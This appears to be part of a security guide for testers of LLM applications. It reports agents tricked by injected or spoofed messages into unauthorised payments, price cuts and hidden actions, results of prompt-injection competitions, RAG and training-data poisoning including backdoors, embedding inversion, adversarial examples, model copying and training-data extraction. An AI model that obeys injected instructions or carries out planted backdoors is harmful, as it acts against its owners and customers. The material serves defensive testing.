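**False messages between agents.** Some applications divide work among several agents. For example, a support assistant that can't pay refunds might ask a payments agent to pay them. An email containing injected instructions could make the assistant falsely report that it has checked the customer's receipt and request a $180 payment. The payments agent sees only the assistant's request, which it has more reason to trust than a stranger's email, even though the stranger in effect wrote the request too.

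An attacker can also pretend to be someone the agent trusts. Wallace and colleagues tried GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office, taking orders, setting prices and talking to customers over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red sent the real agent a message with invented details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. The agent relied on the message itself as evidence of who sent it. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new product worth over $100 to sell for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

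### Runaway cost

An attacker can also make an agent waste its owner's money. Companies usually pay for a model by the token, and each turn of the loop resends the whole context window. A task that never finishes, such as a search for a document that doesn't exist, can keep the loop going for hundreds of turns.

Suppose one email causes 200 calls to the model, each with 20,000 tokens of input, at $4 per million tokens:

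200 × 20,000 = 4,000,000 tokens, and 4 × $4 = $16.

A thousand such emails would cost the company $16,000 and the sender almost nothing. If the company has set a spending limit, the assistant stops working when it reaches the limit, and honest customers get no replies. This can also happen without an attacker, such as when the assistant and another company's automatic reply system keep answering each other. A limit of 20 calls per email would reduce the cost of each attack email to $1.60, but it would cut off any honest request that needs more calls.

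### How often do these attacks work?

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest early attempt to measure this, a public competition. It ran on the website of the AI security company Gray Swan from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

Participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They didn't know which model they were attacking. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to get it to disclose another patient's record. An AI system judged each submission, and government experts reviewed appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour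 the attackers targeted.

Zou and colleagues report a success rate of 5.7% for direct injection and 27.1% for indirect injection. Indirect attacks succeeded more often in all three categories of harm for which both figures exist, and the gap was widest for forbidden actions (4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect). These percentages are shares of user sessions, and an attacker could try many times in one session. Only about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded.

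Attacks often transferred from one model to another. Those that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. A company can't assume that an attack developed against someone else's model will fail against its own. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. More capable models weren't consistently safer.

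Gray Swan held a second competition in late 2025, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The competition covered only indirect injection, and attackers usually had to hide the attack as well as carry it out. In one scenario, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary it gave the user.

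| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successful attempts | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| What counted as success | Breaking a stated policy | A harmful action, usually with no sign of it in the final answer |

The two percentages are close, but they come from different tasks, so they don't show whether agents became safer during the year. The second task was harder because attackers had to hide the attack, but easier because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know as much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

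Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. The success rates count every failed draft of an attack, so they mostly measure how hard it is to find one that works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again.

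Attacks transferred between models as unevenly as in the first competition. In the follow-up test, the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. A tester with little time might therefore start with attacks that have worked on a resistant model. Imitating the model's own reasoning was the most successful technique overall, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models use style to infer who is speaking.

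The newest models appear considerably more resistant. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then reran the human attacks from the second competition against it. None succeeded, apart from one that the automatic judge had misgraded. This is a weak test because people had written those attacks for older models. The researchers also used GPT-Red to write new attacks for the same scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and fewer than 4% succeeded. However, OpenAI was again testing its own model, this time with an attacker whose methods had been part of the model's training.

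Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty, co-sponsored by Reflection, in which people attack the software that companies use to run their agents. The first two competitions relied largely on simulated tools or prepared settings, so they tested the model with few of the filters and permission checks that a finished product has.

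## How can an attacker corrupt the data a model retrieves or learns from?

An attacker can plant text in the store an application retrieves from or in the data used to train a model. Security researchers call both data poisoning. Planted text in a retrieval store can change the application's next answer, but it usually stops mattering once someone deletes it. Planted text in training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. Its influence then becomes part of the model's weights, so deleting the document doesn't remove it.

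### How a retrieval store picks documents

A separate embedding model turns each passage in the store into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks a question, the code embeds the question too, scores every passage by how closely its embedding matches the question's, and gives the LLM the few highest-scoring passages.

One common score is the dot product, in which the code multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose each had only two. A question about returning a kettle has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the refund policy has (0.6, 0.8), and the staff parking rules have (−0.6, 0.8).

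Refund policy: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

Parking rules: 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The code picks the refund policy. The score measures only closeness in meaning, so a false refund policy written by a stranger can score as high as the real one.

### What a poisoned document has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The poisoned text must score high enough for the code to fetch it (the retrieval condition), and it must then lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). For example, a text meant to make the support assistant promise refunds without receipts must resemble customers' questions about refunds and state the false rule convincingly.

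The researchers tested this on three public collections of documents, with 100 questions for each. For every question, they chose a wrong answer and added five poisoned texts supporting it. The system fetched five passages per question. In the harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't see the documents or query any part of the system. On Natural Questions, a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, Google's PaLM 2 still gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Seven other models did so for 88% to 97% of them.

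Five texts are about 0.0002% of that collection, but the model reads only five passages from it, and about 96% of the passages it read in this test were the attacker's.

Texts that met only the retrieval condition reached the model every time but produced the wrong answer for only 3% of questions. Texts that only stated the false answer, with nothing added to help the retriever find them, succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and every time on another collection. The retriever can find such texts without help because a passage about a subject tends to resemble questions about it. A supplier could therefore poison the support assistant's answers just by writing a plausible falsehood in a product manual.

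Unlike a prompt injection, a poisoned text does not need to contain any instructions. Training a model to ignore commands in documents probably gives little protection, because the assistant is supposed to rely on the facts in the documents it retrieves, such as a refund policy.

### Later tests and defences

PoisonedRAG did less well when other researchers tested it. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and measured a 62% success rate for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions. They scored the answers differently, which may explain part of the gap. When they added more passages containing the correct answers, the rate fell to 11%. One version of CorruptRAG, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) designed to use only one poisoned text per question, still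 reached 50%.

Extra correct passages help because they compete with the poisoned ones for a place in the model's input. But a company may have only a few. If its refund rule appears in one document, an attacker can outnumber it by planting two.

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) summarises three published defences:

- TrustRAG groups similar passages to find suspicious ones, then has the model resolve conflicts between the passages and what it already knows.
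- RobustRAG makes the model answer from each passage separately and combines the answers. It assumes that honest passages outnumber poisoned ones.
- RAGForensics traces a bad answer back to the texts that caused it, after somebody has noticed the attack.

TrustRAG's method suits general knowledge better than company policies, because a model may already know who runs OpenAI but has no independent knowledge of a kettle seller's refund policy.

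Defences can also cause new errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared four answers to each question: with and without poison, and with and without a defence. In one test with a single poisoned passage, their adapted version of TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies out of 100 and introduced it into 20 others. The researchers read those 40 replies and found that many of the 20 where the defence had introduced the false answer mentioned it only to doubt or reject it. By their count, the defence had actually prevented 16 attacks and caused 6.

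They also tried instructing the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, but the share of replies that endorsed the false answer rose from 35% to 61%. Another defence looked for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when one passage was poisoned and none when all five were, presumably because there were no unpoisoned passages left to compare them with. A tester who planted only one document would have missed this weakness.

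A poisoned passage may also need a genuine one to produce a false answer. Suppose an attacker plants a note saying that a company's "Aurora" products carry a lifetime guarantee, and a genuine manual lists a kettle as an Aurora product. Neither text alone contains a false claim about the kettle, but the model can combine them to conclude that it has a lifetime guarantee. Dahal and Xiong test for such cases by removing the planted passage, the genuine one, or both, and checking whether the false answer disappears.

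### Reading the text back from its embedding

An attacker who can only copy the store may still learn what is in it. Some companies treat embeddings as safe to keep because a list of numbers looks meaningless. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, a method for turning embeddings back into text. One model guesses the original text from the stolen embedding. The attacker's code embeds the guess, and a second model compares the two embeddings and revises the guess. The code repeats this until the guess stops getting closer. In the paper's best result, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

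Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to newer embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral. They used 800 samples of each type of text they tested, all 60–80 characters long. Ignoring capitalization, they exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's embeddings, and 18.5% and 31.6% from Mistral's. Inexact reconstructions of ordinary prose were still usually close in meaning.

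The texts behind the health figure were questions to a chatbot, and many probably began in the same few ways, so the figure doesn't show that medical records are easier to recover. The researchers didn't measure how often names or numbers were recovered, which would matter most to the people concerned. Passages in a company's store are also usually much longer than 80 characters.

For this attack, the attacker has to know which embedding model the company uses and be able to query it. Training the two guessing models for OpenAI's embeddings also took about 60 hours on five powerful graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that works on any embedding model without such training and recovers the main meaning of a text. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) suggests protecting embeddings by adding random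 noise, though too much noise would also spoil the search. It is safer to restrict access to the embeddings as strictly as access to the documents themselves.

### Three ways to poison training data

Label flipping works against models that learn from labelled examples. Suppose the company trains a small classifier on old refund claims, each marked "genuine" or "fraud". An employee who changes some marks from "fraud" to "genuine" teaches the classifier to let similar claims through. The claims don't change, so someone who checks only their wording will find nothing wrong.

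General poisoning makes the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corruption and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

C and a depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. For a given model and stage of training, causing the same damage requires the same share of bad text in the training data, so an attacker needs 20 times as much bad text if the dataset is 20 times as large.

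A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoored support assistant might approve every claim that mentions a certain made-up product code and handle all other claims correctly. Ordinary quality tests would miss the backdoor because they wouldn't include the code.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence against researchers' earlier assumption that a backdoor, like general damage, requires a certain share of the training data, often 0.1%. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's learned numbers). At the standard setting, each model trained on about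 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on far more clean text than the smallest.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The models wrote normally without the trigger.

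The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares the smallest and largest models.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to reach 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

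The same 250 documents were enough even when their share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. Under the assumption that an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, attacking the largest model would have taken about 620 times as many documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning is closer to the support assistant's case, since the company fine-tuned its model on old tickets. In the experiment, however, the attacker wrote both the request and the reply, whereas a customer writes only one side of a ticket and staff write the other. That protection weakens if the company later trains on the assistant's own replies, which an attacker may have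 influenced through prompt injection.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers didn't know whether more harmful ones would take more documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic adds that the trend may not hold for larger models, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

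### Getting into the data and surviving later training

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how hard that is for someone who can only post comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the attack on saved copies of pages, so they planted nothing in public. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text kept the planted comment on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of what it kept passed the quality filters:

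0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automation. But some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In a separate test, this rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims. Gibberish documents like those in the 2025 study may therefore be among the easiest to remove.

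Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor, one that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker, survives later training. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

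Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data. With the rare trigger, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The experiments differ in many ways, but a small fixed number of documents evidently doesn't guarantee every kind of backdoor.

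It is also unclear whether larger models resist poisoning better. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and less of it remained in larger models after fine-tuning. The results may differ because a fixed command and a general preference persist differently. Neither team tested models anywhere near the size of the leading commercial ones.

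### What a tester can check

A tester of the support assistant can begin by listing every source that feeds the retrieval store or the training data, and asking who can write to each. Often the official owner is not the only person who can. A shared folder may accept files from contractors, and a nightly job may copy in supplier manuals that no employee reads. For the fine-tuned model, the tester should ask who chose the tickets, who could edit them or their labels, and whether anyone removed suspected fraud before training.

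The tester next examines provenance, the record of where each item came from, who added or changed it, and when. The tester can pick a few of the assistant's answers and ask the company to trace each one to a passage and then to the person who added or changed it. The company should also have kept an exact copy of its training data, which it needs to investigate suspicious behaviour and to retrain without the bad records. Hu and colleagues argue for preferring trusted sources, but they doubt that filters can catch every poisoned document, especially one that reads like ordinary text. They put more weight on checking an agent's commands before they run.

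With the owner's permission, a tester can also try the route with a harmless marker document. The document contains a made-up fact that no real customer will ask about, such as the lid colour of a kettle that doesn't exist.

1. Add the marker through an account with as little access as a real attacker would have, and record whether anyone has to approve it.
2. Ask about the imaginary kettle, and check in the logs whether the code fetched the marker and whether the model repeated it.
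3. Run the question again with the marker taken out of the model's input and the other passages left in the same order. If the answer changes, the marker caused it.
4. Delete the marker at its source, then check that its embedding and any stored copies have gone too.

No true text competes with a marker about an imaginary product, so this test shows only that planted text can reach the model. To learn whether planted text can prevail over true text, the tester needs a test copy of the store, where a marker can contradict a real but trivial fact. Testing both with one marker and with several would show whether a detector fails in the same way as the one in Dahal and Xiong's test.

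The tester should also find out who can read or export the embeddings, and whether the assistant ever retrieves staff-only passages when answering a customer.

Training is harder to test this way because each trial requires training a model. A company that fine-tunes models could add a harmless trigger to a copy of its data and do a small training run to see whether its checks detect the trigger. Testing the finished model can't rule out a backdoor, since the tester would have to guess the trigger. The same is true of a downloaded model, which may also carry malicious code. The tester can report who was able to plant something and whether the company would have noticed, but not that the model is clean.

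## How can a model be fooled, copied or made to reveal its training data?

An attacker can exploit a model without planting anything in it, by choosing what to send and studying the answers. In evasion, the attacker makes small changes to an input that can cause the model to misjudge it. In extraction, the attacker records enough answers to train a copy of the model. Some answers also reveal what was in the training data. Researchers first developed these attacks mostly on classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "genuine" and "fraud", and the new courses still teach these attacks.

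### Fooling a classifier with small changes

During training, a neural network adjusts its weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. In evasion, the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a simple way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

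x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input (for a picture, the brightness of every pixel), x' is the altered input, and L is the loss. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. FGSM therefore brightens or darkens each pixel by the same small amount, ε, whichever increases the loss.

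Take a simple linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s in pictures of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1. The model multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then converts the score into a probability that the picture shows a 3:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

One picture of a 3 scores 1.0, a probability of 0.73. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the weights average 0.05, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03. Changing every pixel in the direction that lowers the score can shift it by up to

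784 × 0.05 × 0.03 = 1.176

The score falls to −0.176 and the probability to 0.46, so the model now outputs "7". The shift is smaller if some pixels are already at 0 or 1 and can't go any further.

No pixel has changed by more than 3% of its range, but all the changes push the score the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically move the score by only about 0.04 (0.03 × 0.05 × √784) if all the weights were equally large.

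Goodfellow and his co-authors tried this on a real model of the same kind with a larger ε of 0.25. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. A more complex network, which had to recognise all ten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures. When the researchers trained a similar network on altered pictures as well, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%.

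In a linear model, one step of FGSM finds the most damaging change, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time. If a step takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses for each picture were very similar, so the researchers concluded that other attacks using only the gradient would probably do little better. Networks they trained against PGD still recognised over 89% of attacked digits, but only 46% of attacked colour photographs.

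Goodfellow's team thought deep networks were vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this explanation, because the networks tested did not behave linearly between a picture and its altered version. FGSM and PGD work whether or not the explanation is right.

These methods suit pictures because every pixel can change a little. A fraudster can reword a refund claim or ask for less money but can't change the age of the customer's account, and a malware author has to keep the program working. *Retex*, Belt's account of qualifying as a Certified Offensive AI Expert with the training company Hack The Box, describes two other attacks that the course teaches. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that makes the model put an input in a different category. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes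 only the few parts of an input that most affect the answer, so it is closer to what a fraudster could do.

Calculating a gradient normally requires the model's weights, which outsiders seldom have. But adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can develop them on a copy of the target model. In one of Goodfellow's tests, pictures altered to fool one network also fooled a second network 40.9% of the time.

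### Copying a model through its answers

To copy a model, an attacker sends it many inputs, records its answers and trains another model on the pairs. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish accuracy, where the copy does the task as well as the original, from fidelity, where it gives the same answers on every input. A rival company mostly wants accuracy, while a fraudster wants fidelity because a copy that makes the same mistakes lets him find claims it wrongly approves and submit them to the original.

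Carlini's team went further and recovered some of a commercial model's actual weights. In its final step, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers, called its hidden state, by a large table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while h is usually in the thousands. The list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same h patterns for every prompt. The researchers collected more than h lists and calculated how many were independent of one another, which gave them h. They also recovered the table of weights from these lists, but with its columns mixed together in a way they couldn't undo.

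OpenAI's interface let customers make chosen tokens more likely, but showed the probabilities of only the top five. The researchers reconstructed the full list of scores from many such queries. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They also found the exact hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the whole last layer of one version would cost about $2,000.

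OpenAI had approved the experiment, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces afterwards. The researchers saw no obvious way to extract more than the last layer and no immediate practical use for the result. It still matters to testers because two convenient options in an interface exposed part of the model.

### Large-scale copying in 2026

The copying that developers reported in 2026 targeted abilities, such as programming, and did not require recovering the model's weights. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax,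 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same narrow ability.

People who copy models especially want the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it contains steps that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract this reasoning in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains one of the methods. OpenAI gives customers the reasoning as an encrypted block, which their software sends back with the next request.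 The operators took a block from one conversation and asked a model in a different conversation to write out its contents. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the model had legitimate access to the text and acted as a confused deputy. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users but didn't say how many succeeded.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of the campaign to Moonshot, which had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. A 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, names six companies and calls distillation the core of their AI development. But its list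 of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 is at best loosely worded, because it includes GPT-5, which came out months after R1's original release. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the US developers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission.

Both developers say their defences have improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the amount of data copiers collect has fallen by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Hiding the reasoning makes a copy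 less useful but can't prevent copying, because customers still receive the answers and can train on them.

### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients' records, proving that someone's record was among them would reveal that person's diagnosis.

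Models tend to predict their training examples better than new ones, so in the simplest test, the attacker measures the model's loss on a record and guesses that the record was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. However, an easily predicted record has a low loss even if it was not in the training data. To account for this, stronger attacks train similar models on known data to learn how membership changes a model's behaviour. *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (2024) calls these "shadow" models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that such attacks can succeed on LLMs, but the most advanced ones usually need too much computation to run at that scale.

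The tests that need less compute are often weak on LLMs. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train LLMs on huge datasets, often using each text only once, so a single text may leave little trace. Texts inside and outside the training data also overlap so much that the distinction blurs.

Some tests that seemed to detect training data were measuring other differences between texts. Researchers need texts that the model did not train on for comparison, and they often collect these afterwards, for example by taking articles published after training ended. A test can then separate old articles from new ones without detecting membership. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) showed this with a simple classifier that looked only at which words a text contained, without consulting the model. It found strong differences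 between "members" and "non-members" in all six datasets they took from published work.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) makes the stronger claim that nobody can measure how reliable any such test is, including future ones, without a proper sample of texts the model didn't train on. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tries to compare attacks more fairly. It covers 15 attacks on four openly available models and matches members with non-members by quality, date and wording. It also includes a deliberately unmatched set to show how much poor matching changes the results.

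A company can avoid the problem for its own fine-tuned model by leaving a random sample of records out of training. The tester can then check how often an attack wrongly identifies these records as training data. Even a 5% error rate would mean 500 false identifications among 10,000 records that were not used in training.

### Recovering memorised text

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive record, that is strong evidence that the record was in its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, including some that appeared in only one training document. Larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

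Training a model to behave as a chatbot can hide memorised text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After several hundred repetitions, it usually began producing other text. Most of this was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the prompt made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times as often as it normally did.

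*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested whether four commercial models would reproduce text from 14 books. The researchers recovered two entire in-copyright books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases, they recovered only part of the first chapter before the model's output diverged from the book. They usually made only one attempt per book, so the models may have memorised more than the tests found. They warn against using the results to rank the models.

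*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covers 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. It measures how likely each model is, given a passage, to produce the next 50 tokens exactly. The results varied widely, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books. In *Memorization* (2025), Ma, Domingo and colleagues found that popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contained more copies of them.

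Although an old support ticket exists in far fewer copies than *Harry Potter*, a model may retain more of it than of a single web page from its original training, because companies often fine-tune on a small set of records and repeat the set several times.

### Which of these belong in a test of an LLM application?

Suppose the kettle company uses its small fraud classifier to approve refund claims automatically. Evasion then belongs near the top of the test plan, because a fraudster can keep altering a claim until the classifier approves it. The tester should check whether customers can see an exact fraud score, because an attacker could use it to see whether each change had helped, and it would make the classifier easier to copy. Evasion of malware detectors deserves similar attention, since an attacker who can buy the product can practise against it in private.

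Gradient-based evasion is seldom worth a tester's time on the support assistant itself. A word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.03, the tester usually doesn't have the model's weights, and ordinary rewording may be enough, as it was against Microsoft's classifier in EchoLeak. The method is more relevant if the assistant reads images or runs on a model with publicly downloadable weights. Some automated prompt searches also adapt it to text.

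Model extraction mainly concerns companies that sell access to their own models. A copy of the support assistant, which answers questions about kettles, would be worth much less than its customer records. A short check is usually enough for an assistant like this. It covers each account's usage limits and whether the interface returns token probabilities or raw reasoning that customers don't need.

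If a company has fine-tuned a model on private records, the tester should test it properly for memorised text. The tester can give the model the first half of some old tickets and see whether it completes the names, addresses and order numbers in the second half. The tester should also give the same prompts to the original model, because any model can guess common phrases such as "Kind regards" without having memorised a ticket. A membership test is worth adding if merely being in the data is sensitive, as at the clinic, and if the company kept a random sample of records out of the training data. The support assistant can look up customer records directly, so the tester should first check whether it will reveal them when asked.

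## How can an attacker get in through models, packages and servers supplied by others?

An attacker can tamper with a model, package or server that a company gets from someone else, then wait for the company to use it. The attacker never has to email the support assistant or query its model. One altered package can reach thousands of companies, and it runs with whatever access each company gives its own software.

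An application like the support assistant may take six kinds of things from outsiders.

| What the company takes | What it trusts | How that trust can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file contains only a model, which behaves as described | Loading the file runs hidden code, or the model has a backdoor |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model) | The adapter changes only what its description mentions | Hidden code or a backdoor, as with full weights |
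| Datasets | The examples are genuine | Someone has poisoned them, or a loading script runs malicious code |
| Code packages | The package comes from its usual developers | An attacker steals their publishing credentials or registers a misleading name |
| Agent tools and skills | The tool does its stated job and nothing else | It contains malware or hidden instructions |
| Hosted services | The operator protects the data and keeps running the same model | Someone breaks in, or the operator changes the model unannounced |

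### Model files that run code

A trained model is mostly numbers, but opening one can run an attacker's code if it was saved with pickle, Python's built-in method of storing objects, which many developers use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function and call it, which a legitimate file might do to rebuild a table of weights. A malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the computer while the model is still loading, before anyone has asked it a question.

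Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors. It stores a short header with the name, shape and position of each table of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program can read the weights without running anything from the file.

PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, still accepts pickle files, but by default its loader runs only approved operations. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a new scanner, reports that restricted loaders often block harmless models too, which gives users a reason to turn the restriction off. It also reports that pickle was still common in popular Hugging Face repositories created over the past year.

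### What the scanners miss

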